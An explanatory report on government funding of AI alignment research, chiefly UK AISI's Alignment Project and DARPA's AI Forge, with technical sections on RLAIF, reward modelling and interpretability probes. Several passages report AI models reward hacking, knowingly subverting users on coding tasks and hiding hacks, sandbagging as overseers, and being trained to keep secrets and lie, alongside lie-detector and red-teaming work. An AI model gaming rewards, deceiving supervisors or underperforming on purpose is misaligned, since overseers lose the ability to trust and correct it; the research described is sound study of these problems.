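# Public funding of AI alignment research in national AI strategies

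## What is alignment research, and how does public money reach it?

AI alignment research is the study of how to make an AI system pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations they did not foresee. Several governments now fund some of it. The UK government's February 2026 press release *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* uses "alignment" in nearly the same sense, to mean steering advanced AI systems to act reliably as people intend, without unintentional or harmful behaviours.

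The systems public funders mostly have in mind are large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and Claude. Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind), build these models in two stages. In the first, called pre-training, the lab feeds a neural network a very large body of text and has it predict, at each point, the next word or piece of a word. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm slightly adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the correct continuation more probable. The network learns a great deal about the world this way, but it has only been trained to continue text, so it may well follow a question with another question instead of an answer.

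Post-training turns this text predictor into an assistant or agent that behaves as intended. The lab usually starts with examples of good answers, which the model learns to imitate. The lab then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model produces several outputs, a scorer rates them, and training makes outputs like the high-scoring ones more likely. The scorer can be a person, a program that checks whether code runs, or a reward model, a second model trained to score outputs.

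Alignment is a research problem because a model can earn a high score in training without doing what the lab meant the score to measure, and because good behaviour in training may not carry over to unfamiliar situations. In *Our priority research areas*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025) asks the researchers it funds how to prevent AI systems from carrying out dangerous actions even when they may attempt them, and how to design systems that do not attempt them in the first place. Researchers often call the first problem "control" and reserve "alignment" for the second, but AISI's alignment fund pays for work on both.

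Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a post-training method that trains a model using an AI's judgments, rather than a person's, of which outputs are better. Anyone looking for public funding of RLAIF also has to search for terms such as post-training, reward modelling and scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI work that people cannot easily check).

Mechanistic interpretability explains a model's behaviour by the computations inside it, and researchers usually apply it after the model has been trained. Governments mention it explicitly. The US strategy of July 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), has a section on interpretability, control and robustness, which acknowledges that technologists often cannot explain why a model produced a specific output. None of the three actions in that section mentions post-training or AI feedback.

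Evaluation means testing what a trained model can do, what it tends to do and how well its safeguards hold. Labs evaluate their models during development and before release, and some public bodies run their own tests. An evaluation can reveal that a model misbehaves, but correcting the behaviour is separate work, so a budget for testing does not necessarily fund alignment.

### From a strategy to a result

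Public money goes through several steps before it changes anything in a model. It starts with a sentence in a national AI strategy, which here means a government's published plan for AI, together with the budgets and programmes that carry it out. That sentence leads to a budget line, then to a call for proposals, an award, a finding and, ideally, a developer who uses the finding. A headline about "funding for AI safety" can refer to almost any of these steps, and the process can break down at any of them.

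A national strategy often recommends research without committing anyone to a sum. The US plan recommends a technology development programme on interpretability, control systems and adversarial robustness (a model's resistance to deliberate attack), led by the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) with the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) as partners. The recommendation includes no amount or date. The agencies did act on it, and DARPA (2026) quotes it in its report for AI Forge, the resulting programme. DARPA announced AI Forge on 1 June 2026, more than ten months after the plan came out on 23 July 2025.

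The money comes from a budget line that usually covers much more than alignment. Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, from June 2025, lists £2bn to carry out the UK's AI Opportunities Action Plan, including £240m for AISI. The £240m pays for the whole institute, including its work on cyber misuse and on how AI influences people's opinions. The UK government's *£55 billion R&D funding boost to unlock UK breakthroughs*, a later release that allocates money from the same Spending Review, also lists £240m for AISI. This is almost certainly the same money, so adding the two figures would count the institute's budget twice.

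The call for proposals turns the sum into questions that researchers can answer. A promised call may never open, so it can be premature to count it as funding. In February 2026, the AI Security Institute (AISI) named the winners of its first alignment round in *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* and promised that applications for the next round would open that summer. By mid-August, AISI stated on *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to run other academic grants.

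Awards are firmer, but they are still promises to pay. More than 800 teams applied to that first round, and the AI Security Institute (AISI) shortlisted 101 proposals and funded 60. According to its *How to apply* rules, AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and makes advance payments only in exceptional cases. Most of the money would therefore normally still have been in the funders' accounts on the day of the announcement. The UK government described the fund's £27m as "now available" in February, and AISI later described it on the project's own site as awarded, but neither description means the money had been spent.

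The gap can be far wider in procurement. Brookings' *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026* (2026) counts US federal AI contracts of every kind. It puts the money that agencies had obligated, or legally committed, at $7.2bn and the potential value of the same awards at $91.8bn, nearly thirteen times as much. A journalist could report either number as federal spending on AI.

The research then has to produce findings, and other people have to use them. AISI requires a final report on findings and impact, and its staff check whether the project met the agreed outcomes. It also scores applicants on how they plan to get results to the people who could apply them. Its published procedure ends there, without a step for adoption by a lab. AI Forge ends at a similar point. GovSignals, the company that runs the programme's platform, lists a demonstration to the programme's Governing Council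 as the last step on its website *About AI Forge*. In late August 2026, that site listed 129 participating institutions, no active projects and no published outcomes. AI Forge was new, so the zeros don't show that it had failed, but they do show that a programme can bring in many institutions before it has paid for any research.

### Who chooses the questions

Governments fund alignment research through research councils, mission agencies, in-house institutes, and grants of computing time or model credits. The route largely determines who decides what gets studied.

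Research councils leave most funding decisions to researchers. A council such as NSF or UK Research and Innovation (UKRI) typically announces a theme, academics propose projects, and other academics rank the proposals. This suits questions that a field already recognises as good, but it is a slow way to build up a small field, because few academics can apply or judge the proposals. A large AI budget at a council is also weak evidence of alignment funding. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science* (2026) gives a figure of £1.6bn for UKRI's first AI strategy, to last until the end of the decade, and lists uses ranging from health to clean energy.

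At a mission agency, officials pick the problem and researchers compete to solve it. DARPA is the model, and Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) follows it. Universities that apply to DARPA's AI Forge programme respond to challenges published in a series of reports. Each may submit one abstract per cycle, on one challenge, and the Governing Council makes the selection. DARPA drew its challenges partly from a workshop in January 2026 with eight frontier AI companies. Consulting them seems a little at odds with the agency's case for the programme. According to DARPA's *AI Forge* (2026), the announcement of 1 June, many of the problems that matter most for national security remain underexplored because they lack immediate commercial applications. The consultation fits that argument if the companies described what they leave undone, but less well if they listed work they would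 like universities to do for them.

An in-house institute employs researchers directly. Public research institutes, which are state-funded bodies that do or commission AI safety research, vary considerably in size. The AI Security Institute (AISI) is well resourced. According to its *About* page, it has £66m a year, more than 100 technical staff, priority use of public computing worth over £1.5bn, and access to leading models before their release. Its leadership sets the agenda, but the institute is part of a government department and must work within what ministers want. It can switch research questions without waiting for a grant round to end, though it can study an unreleased model only if the developer grants access.

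The Alignment Project, run by the government's AI Security Institute (AISI), does not fit neatly into any of these. AISI lists companies, charities and venture investors among the backers, alongside public bodies from the UK, Canada and Australia. A panel of outside experts guides the research focus, and applicants may propose questions that AISI did not think of. OpenAI, which put in £5.6m, has said that its money does not influence how the fund selects projects, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*. However, AISI allows each funder to review and score applications by its own criteria, so a backer could favour the questions it likes. OpenAI's statement may still be accurate for the first round, which had closed to applicants months before OpenAI joined.

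Computing time and model credits are the fourth route. Cloud computing lets academics run experiments that a university could not afford, and model credits pay for use of a company's models. The US plan recommends more of this through the National AI Research Resource, a pilot scheme that gives researchers access to private computing, models and data. Here the public body usually decides which projects qualify, while the provider decides which models to offer and on what terms. Credits also make funding totals harder to interpret. The UK's planned AI Biosecurity Lab has backing of "up to £300mn", but the Cabinet Office's *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026) lists only £100m of this as government money. OpenAI and Anthropic promise up to £200m in credits, model access and technical support, which can't be spent on salaries and may cost the companies less than the stated value. AI Forge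 capped its first cycle at $1.5m per project, but the cash figure understates what a project uses because GovSignals tells applicants to leave cloud costs out of their main cost estimate.

### What counts as safety research

Two governments' "AI safety" budgets may have little in common, even when the stage and route of the funding are clear. Some cover cyber defence, biosecurity or the ethics of AI in public services, while others cover only alignment. Even within one country, official figures can differ widely, and those for Britain could support an answer of £27m, £240m or £415m for its spending on AI safety.

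| Figure | What the money is for | What the figure hides |
|---|---|---|
| £27m, Alignment Project | Alignment and control research | The public share, and how much is cash |
| £240m, AISI | The whole institute, in allocations for 2026/27 to 2029/30 | Alignment's share |
| £415m, "AI security" package of October 2026 | £165m for biosecurity, £130m for cyber defence, £120m for AISI | Alignment's share of the AISI money |

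The largest number comes from *Budget Bytes* (2026), in which the trade association techUK added up four items that the Treasury had put under one heading. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) does not mention alignment in its description of any of the four. Most of the money goes on using AI to spot disease outbreaks and software vulnerabilities, which is worthwhile but does not make any model more likely to do what its developer intends. Other items are hard to classify, such as the Budget's £40m for a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents with "rogue" AI agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026). Responding to such incidents is closer to policing than to alignment research, which aims to prevent agents from going rogue.

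The AI Security Institute (AISI) also has smaller grant schemes for what it describes as safety research, though much of this work concerns what people do with AI, or what happens around it, more than what the model is trying to do. Its *Grants* page offers up to £200,000 per project for work on problems such as cyber attacks and misuse. A separate scheme has funded 20 projects on society's resilience to AI in settings such as hospitals and energy grids.

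Searching for the word "alignment" does not reliably identify alignment research. The US plan uses the word in an instruction to US CAISI to test Chinese models for alignment with Communist Party talking points, which is a question about political content. It also orders the removal of misinformation, diversity and climate change from the government's framework for managing AI risk. A total for "AI risk" spending could therefore change between administrations even if researchers kept working on the same projects.

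Bookkeeping also makes public funding hard to measure. In *The US Has Committed to Spend Far Less Than Peers*, the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, compared the budgets of national safety institutes. It found no time span for the EU's "initial budget" and assumed five years, so the annual figure depends on that guess. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank, studied five years of US federal AI research funding and complained that agencies do not report such spending in a standard or timely way, especially for individual programmes (SCSP, 2024). Joint funds can also be counted twice. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four Canadian projects that Canada's own safety institute programme pays for as part of the UK-led Alignment Project. Canada can fairly list that million dollars as its own spending while the UK fairly includes it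 in the size of its fund.

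## How does reinforcement learning from AI feedback work, and do governments fund it?

Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) is a variation on an older method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, paid workers read pairs of answers and mark the better one, and the lab trains a reward model on their choices. This typically takes tens of thousands of human labels, and the lab has to collect more if it changes its criteria for a good answer. In RLAIF, a language model marks the better answer instead, and the rest of the process can stay the same.

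Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic introduced reinforcement learning from AI feedback in *Constitutional AI* (2022). They wanted to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without human labels of harm, so they replaced those labels with a "constitution", a short list of principles in ordinary English.

### From written principles to a trained model

In the first stage of training, the model corrects its own answers. Bai and colleagues began with an assistant trained only to be helpful, which often went along with harmful requests. They gave it prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. In one example, a user asks for help getting into a neighbour's wifi and the assistant recommends an app. The researchers then told the model to point out what was harmful or illegal in its answer and to rewrite it. The new answer described hacking as an invasion of privacy and advised against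 it.

The researchers wrote 16 principles for this step and picked one at random for each round of criticism and rewriting. They ran four rounds on each of 182,831 prompts. People had written 42,496 of the prompts, and a model had generated the rest. The researchers then took a model that had only been pre-trained and trained it to imitate the revised answers, adding ordinary helpful answers to the training data so that it stayed useful.

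The critiques mattered less than the revisions. The model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, and larger models produced almost equally harmless answers when they revised without critiquing first. The researchers kept the critique step because it might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect. But a critique is not a dependable explanation of why an answer improved if the answer can improve even when the critique is wrong.

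The second stage is RLAIF itself. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each prompt. Another model, the judge, is given the conversation, one principle and both answers, marked A and B, and is asked which answer fits the principle better. The researchers record the probability the judge assigns to each letter, not just its choice, so a label might be 80% for A and 20% for B. They train a reward model on these labels and use its scores for reinforcement learning.

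People still played a large part in the training. The researchers trained the reward model on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. People also wrote the principles. The researchers admit this was done in a fairly ad hoc way, and they suggested that a wider group redo the list before anyone relied on it.

In the second stage, when the researchers had the judge reason step by step before choosing, its probabilities were almost always close to 0% or 100%, and the model they trained on those verdicts gave more extreme answers. They got better results by forcing every probability into the range from 40% to 60%. The mathematics of the method explains why removing most of the judge's confidence can help.

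### How training can amplify a judge's bias

A reward model gives each answer a number, r. The usual assumption, which Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, set out in detail, is that the gap between two rewards determines how often a judge picks one answer over the other:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

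The probability is 50% when the rewards are equal and approaches 100% as A's lead grows. Training adjusts the reward model until these probabilities fit the judge's labels as closely as possible.

The lab then trains the language model to earn a high reward. If it did nothing else, the model would learn to give only the top-scoring answer, even if judges preferred that answer by 51% to 49%. Labs therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, and maximise:

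expected reward − β × divergence from the starting model

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from the original ones. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes that movement, so a higher β keeps the model closer to the original, even when moving further would increase the reward.

This objective has an exact solution, which *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) derives. The two terms combine into a single divergence between the trained model and a target distribution, plus a quantity that training cannot change. A divergence is never negative, and it reaches zero only when the two distributions are identical. The best possible trained model is therefore the target itself:

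probability of an answer ∝ its starting probability × exp(r / β)

Suppose the starting model is equally likely to give a short answer or a long one, and the two are equally good, but the judge picks the longer one 80% of the time. The judge's odds of picking the longer answer are 4 to 1, so the reward gap is ln 4, or about 1.39. With β = 0.5, training multiplies the model's odds of giving the longer answer by exp(ln 4 / 0.5), which is 16. The trained model then gives the longer answer 16 times out of 17, or 94% of the time, so training has amplified the judge's moderate bias.

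The table shows the share of long answers after training with several values of β, first for this even starting split and then for a model that gave the longer answer 60% of the time before training.

| β | Starting share 50% | Starting share 60% |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 67% | 75% |
| 1 | 80% | 86% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 96% |
| 0.25 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The trained model reproduces the judge's 80% preference only if β is 1 and the starting model gives both answers equal probability. Xiao and colleagues prove this in general and argue that real models never meet the second condition. When they had Llama-2-7B, a small open model, generate pairs of answers, it usually gave one answer a far higher starting probability than the other. Stopping the training early reduces the distortion but can't remove it, because the training target itself doesn't match the judge's preferences.

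A lab could raise β to dampen the judge's bias, but this would also dampen its good preferences. Collecting more labels from the same judge doesn't help either, because a consistent bias doesn't average out as random mistakes do. Capping the judge's confidence directly limits the reward gap. A verdict of 99% implies a gap of ln 99, about 4.6, while a cap of 60% limits the gap to about 0.4.

The long answers are a mild case of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score in an unintended way. Bai and colleagues saw another case in their own models, which, with too much training, became overly harsh towards people who sent harmful prompts or added stock reassurance to most replies. One answer to a question about white superiority firmly rejected the idea, then told the user that they were valued exactly as they were. Presumably the reward model had learned to associate kind words with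 harmless answers, so the assistant learned to add them.

### What the early experiments found

Crowdworkers compared the constitutional models with Anthropic's RLHF models in open-ended conversation. They rated the constitutional models as less harmful at a given level of helpfulness, and the researchers found that these models almost never dodged a sensitive question. The comparison was not quite even, because the crowdworkers were told to prefer an answer that explained its objection over an evasive one. The human labels used to train the RLHF models were collected earlier, without that instruction, and had probably favoured evasive answers. Some of the advantage may therefore come from better instructions rather than from using AI feedback instead of human labels. Even that would count in favour of the method, since rewriting a principle is much cheaper than hiring people to label everything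 again.

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google made the direct comparison between human and AI feedback that had been missing. They trained small language models on the same tasks with either human labels or labels from a much larger model, PaLM 2 L. Human evaluators then compared the trained models' outputs with those of a baseline model that had not gone through reinforcement learning.

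For summaries of Reddit posts, the evaluators preferred the AI-feedback model to the baseline 71% of the time and the human-feedback model to the baseline 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. Neither difference between the two feedback models was statistically significant, and when evaluators compared the two models' summaries side by side, they preferred each half the time. AI feedback did better on harmlessness, with evaluators rating 88% of that model's answers harmless, compared with 76% for human feedback and 64% for the baseline. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human ones.

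The AI judge agreed with human labels on at most 78% of the summaries, and on about 69% of the helpful dialogues and 72% of the harmless ones. Lee and colleagues point out that people judging such summaries agree with each other only 73% to 77% of the time, but their own test included only summaries on which the human judge was confident, so the two rates are not really comparable. Agreement fell to 63% when they used the smallest model they tried as the judge.

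They also found that the order of the two answers affected their judges' verdicts, especially those of the small judges. They corrected for this by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts. This works well for a bias that researchers already suspect, but any other bias carries over into the reward.

In a further experiment, the team dropped the reward model and had the judge score each answer from 1 to 10 during training. This avoids a weakness of reward models, which learn from the starting model's answers and can become less accurate as training changes those answers. Evaluators preferred the direct method's summaries 60% of the time over those produced using a reward model and a judge of the same size. For helpful dialogue, the same model served as both judge and starting model, and evaluators still preferred the result to the baseline 66% of the time, which suggests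 that a model can recognise better answers than it usually gives.

The researchers could check the results only because ordinary people could judge all of these tasks. The experiments therefore don't show whether AI feedback works where people can't tell a good answer from a bad one. Even for easier cases, Lee and colleagues warned that training might amplify a judge's biases, and they recommended that trained human experts remain the standard in fields such as medicine and law.

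### AI judges since 2025

AI feedback now covers more than preference labels. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook, describes how the AI judges that produce these labels also came to be used to evaluate models and, more recently, to provide rubric rewards. A rubric lists the criteria for a good answer, and a judge model checks them one by one. This allows reinforcement learning on tasks such as giving advice, where no program can verify the answer. A rubric makes the standard easier to read and argue about, but a lenient or biased judge is still a problem because a model determines whether an answer meets the criteria.

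A statistical review with the same main title, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), identifies two key questions about the method: how well the AI judge matches human judgment, and how its bias affects what the trained model learns. It also describes recent work that combines many cheap, biased AI labels with a few good human ones and proves that this recovers human preferences under certain conditions. That looks like the right approach wherever good human labels exist, but they may not exist for the hardest tasks.

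Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, tried to do without human labels altogether. The team, mostly from Anthropic, assumed that a pre-trained model already has a concept of, say, mathematical correctness, and that training only has to bring it out. Their algorithm takes a set of unlabelled claims and searches for the set of true-or-false labels with the highest score:

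score = α × mutual predictability − number of contradictions

The algorithm measures mutual predictability by hiding one label at a time, giving the model all the others, and checking the probability the model assigns to the hidden one. Labels that follow a single idea are easy to predict from each other. Contradictions are simple logical clashes, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct. The number α sets the balance between mutual predictability and contradictions. Without the contradiction term, the algorithm could score well by labelling every claim "true", and it nearly always did so in the task of comparing assistants' answers when the researchers removed that term.

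The search typically starts with eight random labels. It then adds or revises one label at a time, repairs any contradictions, and keeps the change if the score rises. Early on, it sometimes keeps a change that lowers the score, to avoid getting stuck with a poor set of labels.

The results were good enough that the researchers at first suspected a mistake, and one of them repeated the work with separate code. Llama models trained on the algorithm's labels reached 77.0% accuracy at checking mathematical solutions, against 78.1% with correct labels, and 90.9% at spotting common misconceptions, against 92.0%. At judging which of two answers was more helpful and harmless, they reached 68.0%, against 65.5% for models trained on crowdworkers' labels.

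The team then applied a version of the method to Claude 4 Sonnet, at the time one of Anthropic's leading models. The pre-trained model labelled 5,000 pairs of answers, and the team trained a reward model on those labels, then used it to train an assistant through reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant matched one trained with Anthropic's production-grade human labels, scoring higher for chat and safety and lower for maths and code. But a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus did the scoring and no people rated the answers, so the test would miss any flaw that both Claude models fail to recognise.

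Another of the paper's results suggests that blind spots can pass from people to models. When Wen and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4o label the helpfulness data, models trained on its labels scored 65.2%, almost the same as models trained on human labels. The researchers suspect that the human data used to train GPT-4o limits its ability to judge. If so, a lab that replaces human judges with a model trained on human judgments may save money but keep many of the same errors.

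The method also has a clear limit, which the researchers demonstrated with a task designed to make it fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, but did not tell the model. The algorithm did no better than chance, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. The limit matters for alignment because a developer's intentions can be just as particular. The researchers accept that people would still have to write the principles and check that the model interprets them as intended.

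Judging by these experiments, Anthropic still had production-grade human labels in 2025, three years after *Constitutional AI*, so AI feedback had not entirely replaced them. UK AISI's *Learning Theory*, a page of research questions for applicants, says most AI companies fine-tune their models to follow human preferences, and predicts that larger future systems will rely on AI-assisted judging for answers that people can't evaluate directly. Outsiders can't easily tell how far any particular lab has moved toward AI-assisted judging, and the proportion probably varies by type of task.

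### What AISI asks researchers to find out

UK AISI is interested in work that people cannot easily judge, which the Google experiments largely did not cover. Its *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* covers consistency training, reward models and the prevention of research sabotage. The Alignment Project's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation*, a nearly identical text on a forum for alignment researchers, presents these as areas the fund wants to pay for.

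Consistency training is UK AISI's name for methods like the one Wen and colleagues developed. The institute sees a use for it in long tasks such as advising on the design of an experiment, where nobody knows whether the advice was good until the experiment has run. Its first question is whether the method can correct a model that starts out misaligned. Wen and colleagues tested a weaker version of this by starting their search with labels that were all wrong. Accuracy fell only moderately because the algorithm gradually corrected the labels. But the model used in the search was an ordinary one, and UK AISI also asks what happens if the weights are adversarial to human values. This is a concern because the algorithm searches for the labels that the model rates as most coherent, and a bad set of values can be fully coherent.

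UK AISI also wants to know whether the method works on large problems. For a short question, it is easy to list related questions whose answers must agree, but for a research plan the model has to find them itself. AISI notes that nobody knows whether checking any fixed number of them is enough to make the whole plan consistent.

An early theoretical paper, *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026), argues that Wen's algorithm, debate between models and repeated self-training all make a model's behaviours more probable when taken together. On this account, coherence prevents a model from fitting a small set of labels too closely, and the pre-trained model is the best available guide to what is coherent because it has learned from the largest sample of data. This helps explain why the method works on arithmetic and common misconceptions. The argument is less reassuring about AISI's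 first question because it depends on the pre-trained model being a good guide.

The questions about reward models are motivated by flaws in human judgment. A rater may have too little time to check a complex program, or may see only part of what the model did. If one model writes a sound analysis and another hides a faulty assumption in a file the rater never opens, the rater gives both the same mark, and the reward model learns to reward both. UK AISI says that, in the worst case, such training could teach a model to deceive its supervisors without being caught. The institute asks researchers to study reward models whose judges see only part of the output. An AI judge could read far more than a person in the time available, but it would also miss a faulty assumption in a file it never received.

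AISI also proposes red-teaming, in which researchers attack a system to find its weaknesses. In an earlier exercise, teams competed to find the hidden misalignment in a model that other researchers had deliberately corrupted. AISI suggests repeating this exercise with corrupted reward models. It also asks for probes that read a reward model's internal activations and flag cases where the model's scores disagree with a separate evaluation.

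A newer question is what happens when developers miss some hacks. UK AISI cites evidence from METR, an organisation that tests AI models, that recent models knowingly subvert what users want on coding tasks. When developers notice a hack, they repair the training task that allowed it, so the hacks that survive may be the hardest to detect. A fall in observed cheating could then mean either that models cheat less or that they hide it better. AISI asks for a theory of this process and suggests testing it with deliberately flawed benchmarks.

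The institute's questions about sabotage also apply to AI judges. It asks how to prevent sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, by a model that oversees other models, and how to design oversight that still works when the overseen model is trying to defeat it. The constitutional method assumes that the judge performs as well as it can. UK AISI also questions whether telling a model to criticise and check its own output, as the method's first stage does, provably makes the model safer than standard training against attacks would.

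### Whether public documents name the method

The term RLAIF does not appear in AISI's post-training questions or in DARPA's report for its AI Forge programme. By contrast, the US AI Action Plan names interpretability, which is also one of the three research areas in the DARPA report. The terms these funders use overlap with RLAIF to different degrees.

| Wording in the document | Where it appears | How close it is to RLAIF |
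|---|---|---|
| Consistency training, or unsupervised scalable oversight | UK AISI | Very close: a model produces the labels that train it |
| Reward model training and red-teaming | UK AISI | Partial: applies to human and AI labels alike |
| Scalable oversight and automated judges, with tests of their reliability | DARPA | Partial: the judges assess scientific results and need not supply a training signal |
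| Training objectives that miss human intent, and advanced fine-tuning | DARPA | Loose: covers post-training of many kinds |

The first row is the best evidence that a government is willing to fund RLAIF under another name. AISI cites work by Wen and colleagues, who used AI labels to train a reward model and then a version of Claude, and asks applicants to extend it. This is a form of AI feedback, although the model searches for coherent labels rather than applying a written principle as a judge.

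The evidence that the United States funds RLAIF is weaker. In its challenge on AI for scientific discovery, DARPA asks for automated judges that would help people decide whether a result is correct and reproducible. Research on when such a judge fails would be useful to anyone doing RLAIF, but a university could meet the challenge without training a model on the judge's verdicts.

The wording of these documents shows that a search for "RLAIF" would miss relevant work at both funders. The term may be absent simply because both documents are organised around problems, and RLAIF is one of several techniques for dealing with them. Interpretability is a whole field, so it makes a more natural heading. The documents come from only two countries, and they do not show that governments have decided against RLAIF or that no public funder names it. A research council may well have funded a project with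 the term in its title. Nor does an invitation to work on consistency training prove that anyone won a grant for it.

Another explanation is that industry already pays for this work. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimates that more than 500 full-time-equivalent staff work on adjusting models by optimising their outputs, mostly in labs' post-training teams, and lists the funder as "most of the industry". For unlearning, which means removing dangerous knowledge from a model, it estimates 10 to 50 staff and lists the British and Canadian institutes among the funders. These figures are rough because the reviewers spent only about two hours on each entry, and the post-training entry leaves out AISI even though the institute had invited proposals on the subject. Still, the difference of at least tenfold in staff suggests that post-training is a much more crowded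 field, which makes it harder to show that a public grant adds anything.

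## How does mechanistic interpretability work, and what are public researchers asked to find out?

An AI judge that sees only a model's answers may reward a convincing lie as readily as the truth. Mechanistic interpretability tries to avoid this problem by examining the computations that produce an answer. This requires access to the model's weights and internal activations, called white-box access, so researchers outside the labs mostly study models whose weights anyone can download.

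### Activations, probes and steering

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and processes them in a series of layers. For each token, the model keeps a list of numbers called activations, usually several thousand long, which every layer reads and adds to. At the first layer, the activations encode little more than which token is in that position, but by the last layer they contain the model's prediction of the next token. Anything the model works out in between, such as the fact that a passage is in Spanish, must be encoded in its activations.

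Researchers usually treat the list as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions and assume that many concepts correspond to directions in that space. A linear probe looks for one such direction. To build a lie detector, researchers collect honest answers and lies, record the activations h for each, and fit a list of weights w and a constant b so that the following formula matches their labels as closely as possible:

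probability of a lie = sigmoid(w · h + b)

The product w · h measures how far the activations point in the direction w, and the sigmoid turns the result into a probability, as it does in a reward model. Not every wrong answer should be labelled a lie, because some may be mistakes. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) counts a reply as a lie only if someone instructed the model to deceive and the model got a statement wrong that it otherwise gets right.

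A successful probe shows that the activations contain enough information to separate the two groups, but not that the model uses this information. The probe may also have detected something that only accompanies lying in the training examples, such as an instruction to deceive.

To find out, researchers have to change the activations and see what the model does. In steering, they add a multiple of a direction v while the model is running:

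new h = h + α × v

If the model uses v to represent a concept, increasing α should make its behaviour reflect that concept more strongly. Removing the v component, which researchers call ablation, should stop any behaviour that depends on it. A large push in almost any direction can disrupt a model, so a fair test also needs pushes of the same size in random directions. According to AISI's *Interpretability*, a page of research questions for applicants, nobody has yet shown that any method of this kind is a reliable, central technique.

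### What an alarm from a lie detector is worth

In *Detecting strategic deception using linear probes* (2025), Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported that a linear probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers while wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary ones. Cooney, Africa and Irving repeated the work at AISI in *Did you lie?* (2026) and found that the released code set the threshold for flagging an answer differently from how the original paper described. After they corrected this, the probe caught 73.2% of deceptive answers.

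Even with the original figure, most of a detector's alarms would have been false if lies were rare. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies, wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and monitors a model that lies once in every 1,000 answers. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are lies, and the detector catches 95 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers, so only 95 of its 1,094 alarms, or about 9%, are correct. The detector classifies about 99% of all answers correctly, which is less than the 99.9% accuracy of a detector that never raises an alarm.

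Laboratory tests can hide this problem because they often use equal numbers of lies and honest answers. In such a test, 99% of the same detector's alarms would be correct. If only one answer in 1,000 were a lie, the detector would have to flag fewer than one in 1,000 honest answers for even half of its alarms to be correct.

A detector like this could still be useful, because it would reduce the reading from 100,000 answers to about 1,100 and miss only five lies. Cooney and colleagues call this use the "weak hope" for lie detection, in which a detector is one of several auditing tools. The "strong hope" is that a detector could support claims such as a 95% probability that a model does not believe it has a certain goal. A developer would need such evidence to argue that a model is safe because it is honest.

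The AISI team tested four lie detectors on 31 open-weight models, which were told to lie about trivia questions they otherwise answered correctly. All four detectors tended to work better on more capable models, which is encouraging, although the test gave the models little reason to hide their lies.

The researchers then trained 13 models to keep secrets. One treats the user as a woman. When it translates "I was very pleased" into French, it uses the feminine form, and its written reasoning cites the user's gender. When the user asks whether it knows their gender, it denies having any information. The researchers kept only the examples in which the model's reasoning showed the hidden belief, because a model that has only memorized a false reply isn't lying.

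The table gives each detector's median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies it catches and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | What it reads | Prompted lies | Trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill's probe | Activations during the answer | 85% | 52% |
| "Did you lie?" probe | Activations as the model answers that question | 81% | 65% |
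| Unrelated questions | Probabilities of "yes" and "no" on 50 other questions | 85% | 50% |

The detectors seem to have failed for different reasons. When the team gave a model the gender secret through a prompt instead of training, the "Did you lie?" probe still scored 85%, so training probably weakened the signal the probe relies on. The other two did badly even on the prompted version, which suggests they had never learned to recognise that kind of lie.

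The fourth detector, an AI judge that reads the model's written reasoning, scored 82% on the trained lies. But the researchers had selected lies that were visible in the reasoning, which gave this judge an advantage. Some such bias is hard to avoid, because proving that a model secretly believes something requires a way to detect the belief. Cooney and colleagues conclude that current methods are far from achieving the strong hope.

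### Sparse autoencoders and circuits

A probe can only find a concept that researchers have thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders are meant to find concepts without labelled examples. They are based on the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that represent them overlap, but that it uses only a few concepts at once.

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that converts the activations h into a much longer list of feature strengths f, most of them zero, and then rebuilds the activations from that list. Training minimises:

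loss = ‖h − rebuilt h‖² + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

The first term penalises reconstruction errors, and the second penalises heavy use of features. If λ is 0.5, a perfect reconstruction with feature strengths that add up to 10 has a loss of 5. A rougher one, with an error of 1 and strengths that add up to 4, has a loss of 3. Training minimises the loss, so it leads to the rougher reconstruction, and anyone who studies only the features will miss whatever that reconstruction leaves out.

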